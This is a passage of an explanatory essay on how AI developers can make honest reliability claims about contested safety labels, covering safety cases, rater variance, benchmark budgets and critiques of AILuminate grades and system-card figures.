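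The case for legitimacy is that people have more reason to accept a rule if they had a fair say in it and can contest it. AI constitutions are written without the elections, judicial review and public records that come with lawmaking, as He and colleagues point out. In an Anthropic experiment with public participation, about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a model, and the principles with enough support across groups with different opinions went into a constitution. The developers still had to filter out conflicts between proposals, such as one to accept people of every race and religion and another not to train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

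He and colleagues think many publicly proposed principles are too vague to work as rules, so a more legitimate policy may be less consistent. Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous proposals in four online public discussions were no better at winning support from both sides, although vague wording is usually defended as a way to let people with different views support the same text. They measured ambiguity with simulated raters. A company may therefore lose little public support by writing clearer rules.

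Even an ideal procedure wouldn't guarantee that the policy gives the correct answer about harm. A believer who loses a fair appeal about a joke has a reason to accept the company's decision to keep it, but she may still think the joke is harmful, and losing the appeal doesn't show that she is wrong.

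## What can a reliability claim about contested safety data mean?

A company has to tell customers, regulators and the public how far they can rely on its labels, even when people disagree about the correct answer. It can do this honestly in several ways, but they mean different things, and the same labels can look excellent or poor depending on which one it chooses.

### Where labels enter a safety case

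A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965, and engineers keep a case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses the idea that AI developers could use a safety case to show a regulator that a product stays below a maximum level of risk.

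*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments, which are rules that connect the evidence to the claims. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives harmful replies in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Its evidence is a sample of conversations in which two labeling teams found almost no harmful replies. For this evidence to support the claim, the company also has to argue that the two teams rarely miss the same harmful replies.

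Joint failures matter most here because they remain even after a perfect adjudicator has settled every disagreement. In the earlier example of 100 items, 20 of them contested, that leaves 1% of the labels wrong if the contested items are harmless and 13% if they are harmful. The company could describe those labels in at least five ways:

| Form of claim | Wording for the 100-item example |
|---|---|
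| Relative to a policy or panel | "Under version 3 of our policy, both teams mislabeled 1% of the items." |
| Relative to a population | "On average, a randomly drawn adult would reject the label that both teams gave on 8.2% of the items." |
| Range over oracles | "Both teams mislabeled between 1% and 13% of the items, depending on which of the listed standards is correct." |
| Uncontested items only | "Both teams mislabeled 0.25% of the clear items. We set aside 20% of all items as contested." |
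| Reproducibility | "A new team from the same pool would repeat an earlier team's label on 86% of the items." |

The policy claim assumes that version 3 classifies the contested items as harmless. The population claim assumes that 60% of adults consider those items harmful, 40% consider them harmless, and all agree about the clear items. All five statements are true under these assumptions.

### Naming a policy or a panel

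Supporting the policy claim requires people who know the policy well to relabel a sample of the items without seeing the teams' labels. The company should publish the policy and explain how these people handled items that the policy left unclear. A customer who has chosen the policy can then rely on the teams to apply it.

The claim misleads when someone quotes the 1% without "under version 3 of our policy". A company can also improve its figures by changing the policy, without improving any labels. If version 2 treated the contested items as harmful, the switch to version 3 alone cut joint failure from 13% to 1%.

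A panel of experts can take the place of a policy. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both good and bad uses. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level training reviewed them. The test covered about 30 AI models, whose answers differed significantly from the experts' assessments of how severe the dual-use risk was. The experts' training qualifies them more to judge what a synthesis would produce than to judge whether its benefits justify the risk.

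### Asking a population

The 8.2% in the population claim is a weighted average:

0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 1% = 8.2%

A company can estimate how often both teams agree on a label that a randomly drawn adult would call wrong, without asking anyone to label the whole dataset. It draws items at random and, for each one on which the teams agree, asks a different randomly drawn adult whether the label is right. The estimate is the share of all drawn items on which the adult says no. With 1,000 items, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points.

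Carelessness would distort this estimate a great deal. The teams agree on 86% of the items, and the average adult accepts the shared label on 77.8% and rejects it on 8.2%. If adults give the opposite of their real opinion 5% of the time, the measured figure becomes

0.95 × 8.2% + 0.05 × 77.8% ≈ 11.7%.

The slips don't cancel out, because people have many more chances to reject a label by accident than to accept one by accident. The company would therefore need to ask some people twice or have them check their answers.

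A careful survey supports a claim about how often the public disagrees with the labels, which is useful for a product serving that public. However, the average disagreement rate, 8.2%, may not be close to any one person's rate. If the same 60% of adults consider all the contested items harmful, they reject the teams' shared labels on 13% of the items, and everyone else rejects them on 1%. If opinions about different items are unrelated, most people's rates are much closer to the average. A company should report how rejection rates vary between people as well as their average.

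This matters even more for small groups. If only 5% of adults, perhaps the people the jokes are about, considered the contested items harmful, the average would be 1.6%, but those adults would still reject both teams' labels on 13% of the items.

### Reporting a range

A range requires a list of admissible oracles, a reason for admitting each, and the label that each gives to every item. The range of 1% to 13% comes from two oracles, one that labels all the contested items harmless and one that labels them all harmful. If the company instead admitted every possible combination of labels for the contested items, joint failure would range from 0.2% to 13.8%, because one combination would match every label that the teams share and another would contradict all of them. The list should therefore contain only whole standards that somebody defends.

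A range is most useful when compared with a threshold. If a safety case allows 15% joint failure, the labels are good enough under either oracle, and if it allows only 0.5%, they are good enough under neither. At 5%, the answer depends on which oracle is right, and the company has to defend its choice of oracle openly.

Nothing in the labels makes 7%, the middle of the range, more likely than 1% or 13%, and a larger sample won't narrow the range. Readers may still take 7% as the best estimate if they mistake the range for a confidence interval. The company should report sampling error separately, because the range doesn't include it.

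### Setting contested items aside

The claim about clear items is the hardest for a critic to reject, because the mistakes it counts are mistakes under every admissible oracle. The 0.25% figure supports the conclusion that the two teams seldom make the same clear mistake, but it doesn't cover the 20 contested items. If a charity wants to use the chatbot to advise people who take drugs, the harm labels for most of its conversations may be contested, and the figure would then be nearly irrelevant to the charity.

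The evidence has to include a way of identifying contested items that doesn't depend on the two teams' labels. Suppose the company treats an item as contested whenever the teams disagree on it. On average it will set aside 14 items, but 7.6 of them will be clear items on which one team made a mistake. Of the 20 contested items, 13.6 will count as clear because the teams happened to agree on them. A separate group should classify the items as clear or contested before anyone compares the teams' labels.

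### Would new annotators give the same labels?

A reproducibility claim can be checked without a source of correct labels. In the example, 86% is the share of items on which two teams from the pool give the same label.

To predict what new annotators would do, researchers need to know why ratings differ. Suppose Ann and Ben rate two replies for harm from 0 to 100:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Joke about a religion | 70 | 30 |
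| Advice about a party drug | 50 | 50 |

Ann's ratings are 20 points higher than Ben's on average, which is a difference between raters. Both replies average 50, so there is no difference between items. But Ann is 40 points above Ben on the joke and level with him on the drug advice. This is an interaction, meaning that the difference between the raters depends on the item. If Ann rates the joke again next month and gives it 60 instead of 70, the change is noise.

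Generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that researchers developed for educational tests, estimates how much each source contributes. With items and raters drawn at random, the variance of a single rating is the sum of four components:

Var(rating) = Var(items) + Var(raters) + Var(items × raters) + Var(noise)

The rater-item interaction can be separated from noise only if each rater rates some items more than once. Otherwise the two are combined in a single term, as in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of essay scores. The difference matters for a contested dataset because noise means that Ann is inconsistent, while a stable interaction may mean that she and Ben have different views about religion.

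The reliability of one rating, ρ₁, is the item variance divided by the total. Averaging the ratings of k separately drawn raters raises it to

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁).

To reach a reliability of at least 0.75, the number of raters k must be at least 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁, where ρ₁ is the reliability of a single rater. *PainterBench* (2026) uses this rule for ratings of drawings. In an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, ρ₁ was 0.39 for creativity, so five raters would be enough. A typical drawing in that collection had eight raters, which gave a reliability of 0.84.

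*Rating the Raters* (2026) points out that a single benchmark score can mix the effects of the model, the test items and the rater. The score can also vary because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Homan, Korn and colleagues note in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that researchers usually collect at most a few of its answers.

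We can measure noise without knowing the correct rating because noise makes ratings differ from each other, but a bias that every rater shares doesn't create such differences. If a reply deserves 60 and everyone in the pool tends to rate such replies 20 points too low, the ratings will cluster around 40. A pool without the bias would produce the same ratings for a reply that deserves 40. Subtracting one rating from another removes both the deserved rating and the shared bias, and collecting more ratings only makes the estimate of 40 more precise.

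Labels can therefore be reproducible and wrong. Suppose the company in the 100-item example takes a majority vote among 101 teams. Each team calls a contested item harmful with probability 0.2, so the majority will almost certainly vote "not harmful". Another 101 teams would return the same label on practically every item. If the 20 contested items are harmful, all 20 labels are wrong.

Real data can be almost this reproducible. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) randomly split nearly 3.4 million survey sessions about characters' personalities into halves and used each half to estimate how 385 traits go together. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.998. The study explicitly treats this as evidence that the shared impressions are reproducible, not that they are accurate.

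### How many raters does it take?

Much of the recent work on this question is about comparing models. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated one model whose answers followed the same distribution as people's and another whose answers were slightly corrupted. They then asked how many human ratings a benchmark needs to detect that the first is better, and whether to collect those ratings on more items or from more raters per item.

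In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) report that for each dataset they tried, including DICES, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total. These smallest budgets almost always used more than ten raters per item, well above the usual three to five. But the best design depends on the score, and they advise using more items to test whether a model matches the majority label and more raters to test whether it matches the whole range of opinion.

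*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Rating a set of documents once each gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice each. But that comparison covered only one and two ratings per document, so it doesn't show whether 20 raters per item would be better.

The 1,000-rating figure may be too low because the simulations treated ratings of different items as unrelated. A strict annotator is strict on every item she rates, and a new panel has a different set of strict and lenient people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real annotators and kept track of who had rated what. For the DICES conversations, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on a score that compares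 the whole distribution of labels. For a dataset of toxic comments that annotators had rated in batches, the total number of ratings needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

The budget for the DICES score was still 1,000 ratings, which covers only ten conversations at 100 raters per item. Ten conversations may be enough to distinguish two simulated models, one of which has 30% of its responses altered at random, but they can't represent all the ways a chatbot might do harm. When only 20% of the responses were altered, even 50,000 ratings weren't enough to distinguish the models by accuracy.

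### Who decides what is contested?

Two of the five claims depend on which items are contested and which oracles are admissible, and a developer who makes those decisions can make its labels look better. Suppose the teams' mistakes on the 80 clear items are concentrated on ten hard ones. Each team gets these wrong with probability 0.33 and the other 70 with probability 0.01, which still averages 5%. The developer now argues that reasonable people disagree about the ten hard items too:

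| | Hard items count as clear | Hard items count as contested |
|---|---|---|
| Items set aside | 20% | 30% |
| Joint failure on clear items | 1.4% | 0.01% |
| Range of joint failure over admissible oracles | 1.9% to 13.9% | 1.9% to 17.3% |

The figure for clear items falls by a factor of more than a hundred, although no labels have changed. But the range gets wider, because the teams' usual answers on the hard items must now be wrong under at least one admissible oracle.

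A developer can therefore cheat on one claim by admitting more oracles and on the other by admitting fewer, which narrows the range. Requiring both claims to use the same list of oracles makes either trick harder. If the developer drops the oracle that labels the original contested items harmful, those items are no longer contested, and the developer has to score them with the clear ones.

Someone other than the developer should still draw up the list, preferably before seeing the teams' labels. People affected by the labels could propose oracles and give reasons, and the list could include the rejected proposals so that readers can recalculate the range with them. Somebody has to reject some proposals, because an absurd oracle that reversed every clear label and called the contested items harmful would raise the top of the original range from 13% to 85%. Even an independent panel would have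 to judge which views about harm are reasonable, though its judgment could be less self-serving than the developer's.

### Can observed injuries settle the matter?

Counting injuries may not avoid these judgments, even if it seems to. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, complains that OpenAI's tests of how that model handles self-harm and mental health measure only whether a reply violated the policy, when the most important question is whether the reply helped or harmed the user.

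Outcomes are a good check on some labels. If people who followed the chatbot's advice about a party drug were hospitalized less often than similar people whom it refused to advise, that would support Ben's view that the reply is safety information. But Ann may care about how many people take the drug, and the advice could make each dose safer while persuading more people to try it. Ann and Ben would then have to agree on which outcome to count.

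Serious injuries are also rare, and the developer never learns of most of them. Even if the developer could trace every user, 300,000 replies without an injury would rule out only injury rates above about one in 100,000, at 95% confidence. A chatbot that gave 100 million such replies could still injure a thousand people.

Filters also hide outcomes, because nobody can observe what would have happened after a reply the user never received. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses as a precaution. A developer could let some blocked replies through at random to see what happens, but can't responsibly do that with the most dangerous ones.

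The joke about a religion may cause no injury that researchers can count. They could still measure whether believers feel humiliated or whether other people treat them worse afterward. A comedian may accept these measurements and still say that hurt feelings are part of living in a free society.

A harm label also applies to the reply itself, regardless of what happens to the person who receives it. Telling someone to take twice the maximum dose of a drug is reckless even if they survive, so good outcomes can't show that such replies were correctly labeled "not harmful".

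### What published documents claim

The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium, tests chatbots with 12,000 confidential prompts about 12 kinds of hazard. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that annotators had to follow a written standard whatever their personal beliefs. Three annotators labeled each reply in the training data for the automatic evaluator, and the majority decided. The evaluator, a group of language models, judges the tested chatbots' replies.

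The resulting grades are claims relative to a policy that a multilingual team wrote in line with American cultural norms. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that there was no public comment period and state that the list of hazards isn't meant for assessing the risk of actual harm. For medical advice, annotators check for a disclaimer and ignore accuracy, so a reply recommending twice the maximum dose of a painkiller can pass that category if it also tells the user to consult a doctor.

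The standard settles some disputed cases in advance. Annotators tend to mark truly ambiguous content as benign, and flag borderline content for further review when they can't decide. A similar rule in the 100-item example would produce the 1% figure without revealing the 13%. Organizations that use the standard may also leave out sexual content and specialized advice where these aren't relevant hazards.

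Most AILuminate grades depend on how a chatbot's violation rate compares with a reference system's. A chatbot is "Good" if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, "Fair" if it is up to three times, and "Poor" above that. The evaluator wrongly flags many acceptable replies, but Ghosh and colleagues argue that the effect on grades is much smaller because it also wrongly flags the reference system's replies.

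Comparing a chatbot with a reference system cancels out the evaluator's errors only when the two systems are about equally safe. Suppose the reference really violates the standard in 1% of its replies and the chatbot in 4%, which should earn the chatbot a "Poor". If the evaluator also flags 2% of acceptable replies from both, the measured rates are about 3.0% and 5.9%. The ratio falls from 4 to about 2, and the grade rises to "Fair". The evaluator may also make more errors on one system, for instance because that system discusses drugs more frankly. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error can span several grades.

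Such grades also go out of date. MLCommons (2026) warns that a benchmark can keep producing scores after they stop reflecting real-world risk. A safety case that relies on a grade should therefore include the grade's date and the version of the standard.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often make policy claims too. In the August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points, for requests that violate its Usage Policy. The test requests were in English and were clear violations, so the figure mainly reflects the judgment of the people who wrote the policy and decided which violations were clear. The margin of error can't account for the possibility that other people would classify the requests or the replies differently.

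Anthropic concentrates on clear cases, so its result comes close to supporting the claim about uncontested items, but it is little evidence about the requests in between. The contents page of a February 2026 system card from Anthropic lists tests with ambiguous contexts separately from those with violating and benign requests, which suits contested data better. To complete the claim, a developer would also have to state what share of real conversations is ambiguous.

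Comparisons between models can also hide the choice of oracle. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Whether a new model improves on both counts can depend on how the developer classifies contested requests. Suppose the old model answers 50 out of 100 contested requests and the new one answers 80. Unnecessary refusals fall from 50 to 20 if the requests are classified as harmless, but unsafe answers rise from 50 to 80 if they are classified as unsafe. A developer could check whether the improvement depends on this choice by scoring both models under each classification.
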